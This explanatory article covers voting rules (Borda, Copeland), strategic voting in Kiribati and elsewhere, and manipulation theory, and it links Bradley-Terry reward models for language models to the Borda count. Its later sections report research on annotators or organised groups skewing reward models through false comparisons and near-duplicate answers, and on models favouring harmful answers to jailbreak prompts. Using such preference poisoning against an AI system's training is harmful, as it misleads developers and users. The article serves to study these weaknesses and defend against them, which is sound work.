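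A larger electorate does not solve this problem. A few more votes usually break an exact tie between two Borda scores, but a Copeland tie can persist as long as every pairwise contest keeps the same winner. The tie also doesn't have to include every alternative in the cycle. McLean and colleagues state that two alternatives alone can share first place only if some pair is tied, but A and C share it in the four-alternative profile, which has no tied pairs.

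In practice, the Copeland rule therefore needs a second rule to break ties. Maskin and the economist Partha Dasgupta have proposed the Borda count, which would choose C over A in the four-alternative profile. This brings back some of the information about the size of majorities, but only after the Copeland rule has eliminated the other alternatives.

### Jumps at 50%

A change in a vote share has no effect on Copeland scores until the share reaches 50%, when it can move a whole point from one alternative to another. In the profile where 51 voters rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, c, a, if two voters move from the first group to the second, 51 voters then prefer both b and c to a. The Copeland score of a falls from 2 to 0, and a drops from first place to last. Its Borda score falls only from 102 to 98. The soft Copeland score, a more recent variant, replaces this jump with a smooth curve.

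The jump makes close comparisons sensitive to sampling error. Suppose 51% of a large population prefer x to y, and a pollster asks 100 people chosen at random. In about 38% of such samples, a majority prefers y, and another 8% are tied. Reducing the chance of a majority for y to 5% would take a sample of about 6,700 people. Each such mistake moves a full point from x to y, however narrow the true majority.

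Discarding the size of majorities can make the result more stable when the relevant vote shares are not close to 50%. Suppose the original profile gives the percentages in a large population. In random samples of 100, the Copeland rule elects a, its winner in the full population, about 97% of the time. The Borda count elects its own population winner, b, only about 75% of the time, because b's average lead of ten points is small compared with the variation between samples.

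### Combining electorates

The Copeland rule also lacks the consistency property that Young used to characterise the Borda count. Take the original 100 voters, who elect a, and add 90 more, with 30 each ranking a, c, b; c, b, a; and b, a, c. On their own, the 90 produce a cycle and a three-way tie. The only winner the two groups share is a, so consistency requires a to win when they vote together. But in the combined electorate, b beats a by 100 votes to 90 and beats c by 120 to 70, so the Copeland rule elects b.

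Any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and always elects a Condorcet winner, must choose a in the first group, declare a tie in the second, and choose b when the groups combine. Someone who thinks a perfectly balanced cycle should not affect the result will count this against all such rules. A defender of Condorcet's principle can reply that choosing a would override the majority of the combined electorate that prefers b to a.

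The Borda count avoids the problem because the 90 new voters give each alternative 90 points. It ranks b first with or without them.

Merlin and Saari's *Copeland Method II; Manipulation, Monotonicity, and Paradoxes* identifies which profiles are susceptible to failures of consistency and to manipulation under the Copeland rule. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any reasonable rule for choosing among three or more alternatives sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Merlin and Saari show that the Copeland rule minimises the theorem's negative aspects when there are three candidates. Other researchers have found that working out how to manipulate the rule can be computationally hard.

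## Strategic voting in Kiribati and in theory

Under many voting rules, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a ranking that is not their true one. In 1991, members of parliament in Kiribati, an island republic in the central Pacific, submitted false rankings in a Borda count to keep two popular politicians out of a presidential election.

### The 1991 nominations

Kiribati's voters elect their president, the Beretitenti, but parliament nominates the three or four candidates from among its own members. Under the *Election of Beretitenti Act 1979*, if more than four people sought nomination, each member of parliament ranked four of them by secret ballot. First to fourth place earned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and anyone left off a ballot got no points from it. The four people with the most points went on to the national election.

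Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, describes the 1991 vote, drawing on a detailed analysis by Howard Van Trease. The first president, Ieremia Tabai, had served the maximum three terms. The government, the opposition, and two groups of independents, Waaki ae Boou and Reitan Kiribati, each put forward two names to succeed him.

| Candidate | Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Points |
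|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
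| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government and Waaki ae Boou had agreed to swap their lower preferences. They wanted to nominate Teannaki and Teiwaki and exclude Tito, the leader of the opposition, and Tentoa, the leader of Reitan Kiribati. The plan worked, and the two allied groups took all four places. According to Reilly, Tito and Tentoa were among the country's more popular politicians, and their absence from the ballot surprised many voters.

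The ballots were secret, but judging by the totals, each allied group seems to have ranked the other's minor candidate above the other's leader, its main remaining rival for the presidency. Of the 41 members, 28 put one of the two leaders, Teannaki or Teiwaki, first. The leaders got most of their remaining points from fourth places. The minor candidates, Boanareke and Tinga, had no first places but together received 25 second places and 26 third places. The opposition probably treated Reitan Kiribati the same way, since Teitiniman received 11 third places and Tentoa ten fourth places.

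If just three of the allies had ranked Tito third instead of Tinga, Tito would have taken the last nomination by 59 points to 57. Better coordination could have removed this risk, because 28 members who spread their points evenly could give each of four candidates 70 points, while the other 13 could give no one more than 52. By the same arithmetic, any 26 of the 41 members could have guaranteed themselves all four places.

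Boanareke and Tinga went back to their home islands and did not campaign. Teannaki won the presidency, beating Teiwaki by 961 votes. Tinga still received 1,581 votes, so Teiwaki might have won if Waaki ae Boou, which he led, had not nominated a second candidate. But he would have needed just over four-fifths of Tinga's voters to prefer him to Teannaki.

Tito won the next presidential election, in 1994, and as president signed the law that abolished the points ballot. Under that law, the *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002*, members cast one vote in each of two rounds, and the top two candidates in each round go on to the national election. The attorney general's memorandum on the law calls the change a simplification and does not mention manipulation.

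The new rule gives only slightly more protection. A bloc can still take every place by dividing its votes equally between two candidates in each round, and in a parliament of 41 this takes 28 members instead of 26. The 1991 alliance had 28, enough to give two candidates 14 votes each against at most 13 for anyone else. RNZ's *Kiribati increasingly in the grip of ‘authoritarianism’* (2024) reported that in 2024 a single party, the Tobwaan Kiribati Party, used its large majority to take all four nominations and block Tessie Lambourne, who had led the opposition in the previous parliament. The ballot later shrank to three candidates, all from that party, according to RNZ's *Kiribati to vote for president on 25 October* (2024). So the Borda count explains only part of what happened in 1991. Both rules let a large enough majority fill every place, whereas a proportional rule would have reserved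 some for the minority.

### Nauru and Slovenia

Nauru, another Pacific island state, has used a variant of the Borda count for parliamentary elections since 1971. Each district elects two or four members, and voters must rank every candidate. First place is worth one point, second place a half, third place a third, and so on. Nauru's secretary for justice, Desmond Dowdall, apparently persuaded the cabinet to adopt this scale as a simpler replacement for the Australian system of transferring votes. Reilly could not establish whether Dowdall knew of Borda's work.

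Nauru's scale favours candidates whom many voters rank first. In the 100-voter profile used throughout (60 voters rank a, b, c; 30 rank b, c, a; 10 rank c, b, a), a scores about 73, b 65 and c 45. So a wins, while b wins under the Borda count.

The scale also changes which strategies work best. With ten candidates, a voter who moves a rival from second place to last lowers the rival's score by eight-ninths of the gap in points between first and last place under the Borda count, but by only four-ninths on Nauru's scale. Burying, or ranking a strong rival below their sincere position, therefore has less effect in Nauru. But moving a second choice up to first adds five-ninths of the gap in Nauru and only one-ninth under the Borda count, so Nauru's voters have more reason to abandon a weak favourite for a stronger candidate they can accept.

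Little is known about whether voters actually vote strategically. Reilly argues that strategic voters in a mass election would need more information and coordination than they are likely to have. But most of Nauru's districts had only a few hundred voters, so this argument is weaker there. Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru, but also very little evidence to rule it out.

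Slovenia's *National Assembly Elections Act* reserves one seat in parliament each for the Italian and Hungarian communities. Slovenia fills them by an ordinary Borda count, in which first place earns as many points as there are candidates and each later place earns one point less. Only about 42% of voters rank a second candidate. If unranked candidates get no points, a voter who names only a favourite in a three-candidate race gives that person a three-point lead over both rivals, while a full ranking would give a lead of only one point over the second choice. A short ballot can therefore be an effective strategy, but a voter who knows or cares about only one candidate would cast the same ballot, so we can't infer from the low rate of second preferences how many voters were acting strategically.

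### Burying and its risks

In the 100-voter profile, the Borda scores are 120 for a, 130 for b and 50 for c. The 60 voters who rank a first cannot give it any more points, but they can take points away from b. If 11 of them falsely rank c above b, b loses 11 points and a wins by 120 to 119. No single voter could have done this, because each false ballot takes only one point from b.

Burying can also backfire. Suppose all 60 put c above b, as in the earlier example of an IIA violation, so that a has 120 points, c 110 and b 70. The 30 voters who rank b, c, a can see that b has no chance, and they prefer c to a. If they all put c first, c wins with 140 points. The 60 who tried to help a end up with their last choice, and the group elects c even though 90 of its 100 members prefer b to c.

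A careful majority can avoid this. Suppose k of the 60 bury b. The other 40 voters already put a last, so they can only change how they divide their points between b and c. At most, they can raise b to 140 − k or c to 80 + k. Both totals are below a's 120 when k is between 21 and 39, so a then wins whatever the other 40 do. But with 11 false ballots, the ten voters who rank c, b, a could restore b's victory by moving b to first place. Finding the safe range requires a good idea of how everyone else will vote, and staying inside it requires getting some supporters of a to bury b and others not to. A parliamentary group can arrange this much more easily than a scattered electorate.

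According to a well-known story, Borda answered such objections by saying that his scheme was only for honest men. The French Academy of Sciences eventually abandoned his method, partly because its members had learned to manipulate it.

The Copeland rule prevents this particular manipulation. It elects a in the original profile, and the 40 voters who put a last cannot change either of a's 60–40 victories. But a Condorcet winner without a majority of first places can be vulnerable. Consider another 100 voters:

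| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a | b | c |
| 35 | b | a | c |
| 25 | c | a | b |

Here a beats b by 65 to 35 and beats c by 75 to 25. If the 35 voters in the second row falsely rank b, c, a, then c beats a by 60 to 40. Since a still beats b and b still beats c, the three form a cycle with one win each. If the Borda count breaks the tie, as Maskin and Dasgupta have proposed, b wins with 110 points to 105 for a and 85 for c. At least 31 of the 35 voters must misreport their ranking for b to win, the same number as under the Borda count alone.

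### Entering clones

A group can also change the result by adding candidates. In the 100-voter profile, a beats b when c is absent, but b wins when c runs. Because b and c are clones, b's supporters may be able to make b win by entering c, without any voter misreporting their preferences.

This strategy becomes more powerful as the number of clones grows. Suppose a fraction q of the voters prefer b to a, and b's side enters k clones that everyone ranks just below b. Then b averages q + k points per voter and a averages (1 − q)(k + 1), so b beats a whenever q is greater than 1/(k + 2). One clone is enough for a faction with more than a third of the voters, and eight clones are enough for any faction above 10%.

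Supporters of a can respond by entering a clone of their own. If every voter ranks it just below a, then a gets 220 points and b gets 170 in the 100-voter profile. With equal numbers of clones the majority wins again, so the result can depend on which side recruits more candidates. Developers can exploit the same effect by entering near-duplicate models on a public leaderboard. Adding clones fails in this profile under the Copeland rule, because a remains the Condorcet winner.

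### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that changing the rule cannot remove every incentive to submit a false ranking, unless the new rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's first choice always wins. Their theorem covers rules that accept every combination of rankings, always choose exactly one winner, and allow at least three alternatives to win.

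The theorem can be proved from Arrow's. Suppose no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking. We can then build a group ranking by taking each pair of candidates in turn, moving both to the top of every ballot while keeping each voter's order between them, and ranking the one the rule elects above the other. Because false rankings never help a voter, this group ranking satisfies the Pareto condition and IIA, so Arrow's theorem implies that there is a dictator. This theorem still applies to rules such as the Borda count, which avoid Arrow's conclusion by violating IIA.

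Every non-dictatorial rule described so far can therefore be manipulated in some profile once it has a fixed way of breaking ties. These rules include the Borda count, the Copeland rule, Nauru's scale and Nehring's Pluri-Borda rule. The same is true if a smooth curve replaces Copeland's jump at 50%, as long as the rule still takes rankings and elects the alternative with the highest score. The theorem is equally relevant when the voters are annotators who misreport which model answer they prefer.

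Exceptions arise when the assumptions change. With only two alternatives, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. If an odd number of voters have preferences that fit Black's left-to-right line, and their ballots must fit it too, nobody gains by misreporting under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice also removes the incentive, but in the 100-voter profile this method has a one-in-ten chance of electing c, which 90 voters rank below b.

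The theorem proves only that some voter in some profile has an opportunity to vote strategically. It does not show how common such opportunities are, how much harm they do, or whether a voter could recognise one.

### Finding a false ballot

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked whether the difficulty of computing a successful false ballot might protect elections. The Borda count and the Copeland rule offer no such protection against a single manipulator who knows every other ballot, because a simple procedure works for both. The voter puts their favourite first, then fills each remaining place with any alternative that can take it without overtaking the favourite. If no alternative fits at some point, no false ballot will work.

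For example, suppose two voters rank b, a, c and a third ranks a, b, c. Under the Borda count, b beats a by 5 points to 4. If the third voter instead submits the false ballot a, c, b, then a and b tie at 4 points, and a wins if ties go to the alphabetically earlier alternative. Moving c up to second is safe because c gets only 1 point. The Copeland rule would elect b whatever the third voter did, because the other two voters both put b first.

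Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found one version of the Copeland rule that is hard to manipulate. It breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the alternatives that each tied leader has defeated. Finding a successful false ballot for this version is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

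Two manipulators working together face a harder problem, because they have to divide points among the other candidates so that none of them overtakes their favourite. In 2011 Nadja Betzler, Rolf Niedermeier and Gerhard Woeginger proved that this problem is NP-hard for the Borda count, and so did a second team, Jessica Davies, George Katsirelos, Nina Narodytska and Toby Walsh.

For the Copeland rule, the known results depend on how many points a tied comparison is worth. In papers from 2008 and 2010, Piotr Faliszewski, Edith Hemaspaandra and Henning Schnoor proved that manipulation by two voters is NP-hard when a tie is worth any value from zero to one point except one half. Their proofs left that case open, although half a point is the usual value.

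These results give real elections little protection against strategic voting, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases as the number of alternatives grows without limit. With three alternatives there are only six possible ballots, and the supporters of a in the 100-voter profile could work out their strategy by subtraction. In Kiribati, the allied groups worked out a strategy for eight candidates.

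Approximate methods also work well on larger problems. In 2009 Michael Zuckerman, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein analysed a method for the Borda count in which each manipulator in turn puts the favourite first and ranks its rivals in reverse order of their current scores. The method needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum required to elect the favourite. In the same work that proved the problem NP-hard, Davies and her co-authors tested two other quick methods, which found the smallest possible coalition in almost all of the randomly generated elections. Manipulation can therefore be hard in the worst case but easy in nearly every election anyone is likely to hold. Not knowing how others will vote is probably a greater obstacle than the computation.

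### How often manipulation can succeed

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) compares eight voting rules in simulations based on three models of how voters' preferences arise. It estimates how often sincere voting is a core equilibrium, meaning that no group of voters of any size can gain by changing their ballots together. The Borda count was among the four most vulnerable rules, along with approval voting, range voting (in which voters score each candidate) and the Coombs rule (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places). The least vulnerable was the Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice.

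A small election allows an exact comparison that includes the Copeland rule. With three voters and three alternatives there are 216 possible profiles. Suppose that each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, independently of the others, and that ties go to the alphabetically earlier alternative. Checking every profile gives the number in which at least one voter could gain by misreporting:

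| Rule | Profiles open to manipulation | Share of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 51 | 23.6% |
| Plurality voting | 36 | 16.7% |
| Copeland rule | 24 | 11.1% |

Half of the 24 Copeland cases are cycles, which *a* wins on the tie-break. The voter who ranks *a* last can then elect their second choice by moving it to first place. In the other 12, a voter can bury the Condorcet winner to create a cycle and so elect *a*. In the remaining 192 profiles, no voter can improve the result by misreporting. The Borda count is easier to manipulate because a voter can change the gap between two alternatives by moving one of them, even when one voter cannot reverse the majority between them.

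The exact figures depend on the tie-breaking rule and on there being only three voters. Random rankings also tend to produce closer contests than electorates with a clear favourite. In a large electorate, a single voter can rarely change the result under any of these rules, so it is more useful to ask how many voters would have to coordinate to change it.

Coalition size may also explain an apparent disagreement about how easily the Borda count can be manipulated. Reilly quotes Donald Saari's claim that the rule minimises the chance that a small group can manipulate the outcome, while Green-Armytage ranks it among the most vulnerable rules. Saari's claim concerns small groups, but the core equilibrium test also counts manipulations that need a large bloc, such as the 28 of 41 members who controlled the nominations in Kiribati.

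## Reward models trained on comparisons as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to people's comparisons of answers rank those answers in Borda order. Developers who train reward models this way rarely intend to choose a voting rule, but the models therefore share the Borda count's sensitivity to clones and burying.

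### Hidden context

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all comparisons come from one underlying set of scores and differ only through random error. In practice they also depend on information that the reward model never receives, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. The annotator's identity is the clearest example, because developers usually pool the data anonymously. Another is the criterion an annotator used, such as helpfulness or safety. Random lapses of judgment also count, since the model doesn't observe them.

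Let u(x,z) be the value of answer x in context z. An annotator comparing x and y picks the one with the higher value in that context, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. Let p(x,y) be the fraction of contexts in which x wins. When z is the annotator's identity, p(x,y) is the vote share of x against y, and fitting the reward model combines many people's rankings into one.

### The proof

Training fits the scores r to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible, usually with a small penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared scores. The penalty keeps scores finite when one answer wins all its comparisons. This problem has a single solution, where no small change in any score improves the objective.

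Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that the model's predicted share for x against y is σ(r(x) − r(y)). A comparison that x wins pushes r(x) up by 1 minus this prediction, and one that x loses pushes it down by the prediction. On average the push is p(x,y) − σ(r(x) − r(y)). At the solution, the pushes from all of x's rivals must balance the penalty:

sum of p(x,y) over all y ≠ x = λr(x) + sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all y ≠ x

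The left side is the Borda score of x per voter. Adding one half, the model's prediction for x against itself, to both sides turns the right side into h(r(x)), where h(t) is λt plus the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over every answer y, including x. The function h is the same for all answers and always increases with t, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score. The published proof argues by contradiction from the same balance condition.

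Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that the condition determines the scores as well as the order. Only the fitted scores make each answer's average predicted win rate, plus the penalty term, equal to its average win rate in the data.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so that the vote shares are exact. It also assumes that developers sample every pair equally often and that the model can give any answer any score. Real data sets are finite, and a neural network cannot adjust each answer's score separately. If scores must be a linear function of an answer's features, the fitted order can differ from the Borda order. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal explored similar links between preference learning and the Borda count in 2014, but their work did not cover hidden context.

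### Fitting the 100-voter profile

By direct calculation without the penalty, the scores that put b ahead of a in the 100-voter profile are about 1.17 for b, 1.03 for a and 0 for c. They imply the following shares:

| Comparison | Share in the data | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.76 |

All three predictions are off by about 14 percentage points, but the errors cancel in each answer's total. For example, a's shares add up to 1.2 in both columns. Collecting more comparisons would not correct these errors, because the calculation already uses the exact shares.

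Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same profile as a counterexample, adding the value each voter gives each answer. Sixty voters rank a first and value it at 10, while the other 40 value it at 0. Ninety voters value b at 3 and the other ten value it at 1. Everyone values c at 2. The average values are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. In every pair, a majority prefers the answer with the higher average, yet the reward model ranks b first.

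The rankings alone do not establish that a is the better choice. If the 60 voters valued a at 4 instead of 10, every ranking would stay the same, but a's average would fall to 2.4 and b would be the best answer.

### Percentiles instead of values

No method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two answers, a and b, and two equally common kinds of annotator. Everyone values a at 0. In one population, half value b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Comparisons split evenly in both populations, so any method has to give both the same ranking, even though b is better on average only in the first.

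Procaccia and colleagues show that the error in the scores can be arbitrarily large even when each annotator chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. If every annotator scores b at 0.69 and a at 0, b wins two-thirds of comparisons. With a still at 0, b also wins two-thirds if half the annotators score it at 6.91 and half at −0.69, although its average score is then 3.11. Increasing the first group's score further raises the average but barely changes b's share of wins, because those annotators already choose b almost every time.

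The fitted scores rank answers by average value if hidden context adds an error to each answer's value, drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary carelessness may produce errors roughly like this, but lasting disagreements about particular kinds of answer do not, because they affect some answers much more than others.

The average value of x is the mean of u(x,z) over contexts. Let F_z(v) be the fraction of answers worth less than v in context z, with ties counted as half. The Borda score of x, divided by the number of answers so that it lies between 0 and 1, is the mean of F_z(u(x,z)). The Borda count therefore replaces each value with its percentile among that annotator's own values. In the 100-voter profile, a's 60 supporters put it in the same percentile whether they value it at 4, 10 or 1,000.

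*Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates the drawback with a hypothetical college-admissions assistant. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so training reduces mentions of the grant. Suppose 80% of users value this information at −1 and the other 20% value it at 10, while everyone values the alternative at 0. The information has the higher average value, 1.2 against 0, but wins only 20% of comparisons.

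Using percentiles also prevents an annotator with extreme views about one answer from outweighing many others with moderate views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether the Borda count is a good choice here depends on whether the strong preferences in the data reflect real need, as they do for the low-income students.

### Other rules from the same comparisons

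The Borda count is the only positional rule that developers can use with pairwise data alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with balanced ballots like those that force equal steps in Young's theorem. The ballots a, b, c and c, b, a split every comparison one to one, and the ballots b, a, c and c, a, b give the same splits. But a positional rule ranks a and b differently in the two cases unless second place is worth half of first.

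The Copeland rule also needs only pairwise shares. Developers could therefore train a model to predict the share for any pair of answers and choose how to combine the predictions afterwards, whereas the usual reward model learns preferences and aggregates them in one step. This approach does not work for rules that need more than pairwise data, such as Nehring's Pluri-Borda rule, which weights each comparison by the rival's share of first places.

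### An experiment with two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, with answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer at position x was worth x if x was below 0.8, and either 2x or nothing above that point, depending on a hidden coin toss. An answer at 0.9 therefore has an average value of 0.9, but its Borda score is only 0.50, the same as an answer at 0.4. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and diverged from the average values.

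Their larger experiment used HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers published by Anthropic. Annotators had judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When the two parts are combined, the criterion behind each judgment is hidden context. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small language model released in 2023, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

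They also tested an alternative called distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one, so that disagreement shows up as spread. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another, the categorical version, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A cautious developer can then compare answers by a low percentile of their distributions. Suppose a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but if both distributions are normal, the safe answer scores higher at the first percentile, at about −0.2 compared with −0.8.

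| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

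The distributional models did worse than the standard model until the researchers switched to the first percentile. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers, which fitting distributions made possible. The fitted distributions also revealed the hidden criterion. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

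These results are weak evidence about the Borda count. The standard model trained on both kinds of data falls between the two single-criterion models, but almost any compromise between the criteria would do the same. The researchers did not calculate Borda scores for the jailbreak answers or compare them with another rule.

The researchers also created part of the conflict between the criteria. In the original data, the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To prevent this, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. The experiment shows that mixing criteria can make a reward model favour harmful answers, but the rates it found are weak evidence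 about systems built since.

Choosing responses cautiously, by a low percentile of their value, can also hurt minorities. In the Pell Grant example, the first percentile is −1 for the information and 0 for the alternative, so a developer who followed it would still omit the information, even if only 2% of users disliked it.

### Uneven sampling and near-duplicates

The proof extends to some kinds of uneven sampling. Suppose developers draw the two answers in each pair independently, choosing answer y with probability μ(y). Without the penalty, the fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which the score of x is the sum of μ(y) × p(x,y) over all answers y, with p(x,x) set to one half. In the 100-voter profile, a's weighted score exceeds b's by 0.1 − 0.4μ(c), so a comes first if c makes up less than a quarter of the sample, and b comes first if c makes up more.

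The link to the Borda count no longer holds when the choice of one answer affects which other answer it is compared with. Suppose nearly all comparisons in the same profile are between a and b or between b and c, in equal numbers. The model can then match the win rates for both pairs almost exactly, so it puts a first, even though b wins about 65% of its comparisons and a only 60%. If nearly all comparisons are instead against c, the model puts b far ahead and predicts that it beats a 86% of the time, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer a.

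Near-duplicate answers have much the same effect as oversampling. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three types of annotator, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, whose combined preferences form a cycle. With three answers, the Borda scores are 1.59 for *a*, 1.50 for *b* and 1.41 for *c*, counting half a point for each answer against itself. Adding an exact copy of *c* raises the score of *a* by 0.45 to 2.04 and that of *b* by 0.64 to 2.14, so *b* takes the lead. A reward model fitted to the larger set also puts *b* first, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

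Their remedy is to weight each answer by how distinctive it is. They represent answers as points in a feature space and set w(y) to the fraction of the space that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the data. In training, they multiply the term for each pair by the product of the two answers' weights, and they weight the penalty in the same way. The resulting scores rank answers by a weighted win rate, the sum of w(y) × p(x,y). A near-duplicate added to the data mostly takes weight from the answer it resembles, so the other scores hardly change.

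In the 100-voter profile, suppose the clones b and c are also near-duplicates in the feature space, so that a has a weight of one half and b and c have a quarter each. Then a and b tie at 0.55, so reweighting removes the advantage that b gained from c but does not put a ahead. Nehring's weights do put a ahead.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored descriptions about romance highest on average, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, it scored descriptions about art highest. The reweighted model's average scores stayed roughly the same.

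This test was designed to include the problem, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to show how often near-duplicates distort real training data. Their guarantee also assumes that answers close together in the feature space have similar value to every annotator, which may not be true of two answers that differ only in one crucial number. The theory requires many comparisons of each pair, but a newly generated answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first, which leaves developers to decide what counts as similar.

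### Annotators' incentives

If the reward model follows the Borda count, annotators can gain by burying a strong rival, which means ranking it below options they like less. In the 100-voter profile, 11 false ballots of this kind are enough to elect a. In a data set with 100 comparisons of each pair from that profile, 11 false choices of c over b, fewer than 4% of the 300 labels, make the fitted model rank a first, even though none of those 11 comparisons includes a.

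Paid annotators may not care which answer wins, and each sees only a small part of the data. Users who rate a product they rely on have more reason to influence it, and an organised group could submit many ratings. Its members would not need to coordinate complete rankings, because each could simply vote against the main rival to their preferred answer whenever it appears.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews methods that train a decision rule while limiting how much participants can gain by lying. These methods come mainly from auction design. They measure each participant's regret, the most that participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed, and penalise rules with high average regret. But training must search for each participant's best lie, and a weak search underestimates regret, which makes the rule look more truthful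 than it is. The paper includes strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

Low individual regret would not be enough for reward models. In the 100-voter profile, everyone's regret is zero because no single voter can change the top-ranked answer, but a group can. Truthful auctions also usually depend on payments linked to the bids, and it is unclear what would replace these payments when people give feedback on answers.

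### How much welfare the rule can lose

Comparisons cannot always identify the answer with the highest average value. Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best alternative's average utility to that of the alternative a rule chooses. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average. In the 100-voter profile where alternative a is worth 10 to its supporters, the best average is 6 and b's is 2.8, so choosing b gives a ratio of about 2.1.

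When voters always choose what they prefer, the ratio of the best option's average utility to the winner's has no finite bound under either the Borda count or the Copeland rule. Suppose 51 of 100 users value x at 0.01 and y at 0, while the other 49 value y at 1 and x at 0. Then x wins by 51 to 49, although the average utility of y is 96 times as high.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that the noise in users' choices reveals some information about how strong their preferences are. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so a higher β means less noise. They suggest a β of about 4.6, at which a user picks a worthless answer (utility 0) over a perfect one (utility 1) 1% of the time. The 51 users who barely prefer x would then choose it only 51% of the time, while the other 49 would choose y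 99% of the time, so x would win just 27% of comparisons.

Noise does not solve the problem completely, because strong preferences have a limited effect on choices. Suppose one user in 100 values a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99 value a at 0 and everything else at about 0.0043. With β at 4.6, every pair splits evenly, so the data give no hint that a is special. Yet its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other answer. In general this ratio is

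K = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

With one comparison per user and many alternatives, no rule can guarantee a distortion below K. Gölz and colleagues show that maximal lotteries achieve exactly K. This rule picks an alternative at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival beats the result more than half the time on average. For the Borda count, they prove an upper bound of K² and a lower bound that approaches β, about twice K, as noise disappears.

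Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that the distortion of both the Borda count and the Copeland rule is at most 2K, regardless of the number of alternatives. The proof for Copeland starts from a pairwise bound, which is that if x beats y by a majority, y's average utility is at most K times x's. If the Copeland winner does not beat the best alternative, it must beat some third alternative that does. Applying the pairwise bound twice gives K², which a finer analysis reduces to 2K. They also show that Copeland's distortion can come arbitrarily close to β when there is little noise, so the bound is nearly tight.

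| Rule | Bound on distortion | Value at β ≈ 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | K | 2.34 |
| Borda count, 2025 bound | at most K² | 5.50 |
| Borda count and Copeland rule, 2026 bound | at most 2K | 4.69 |

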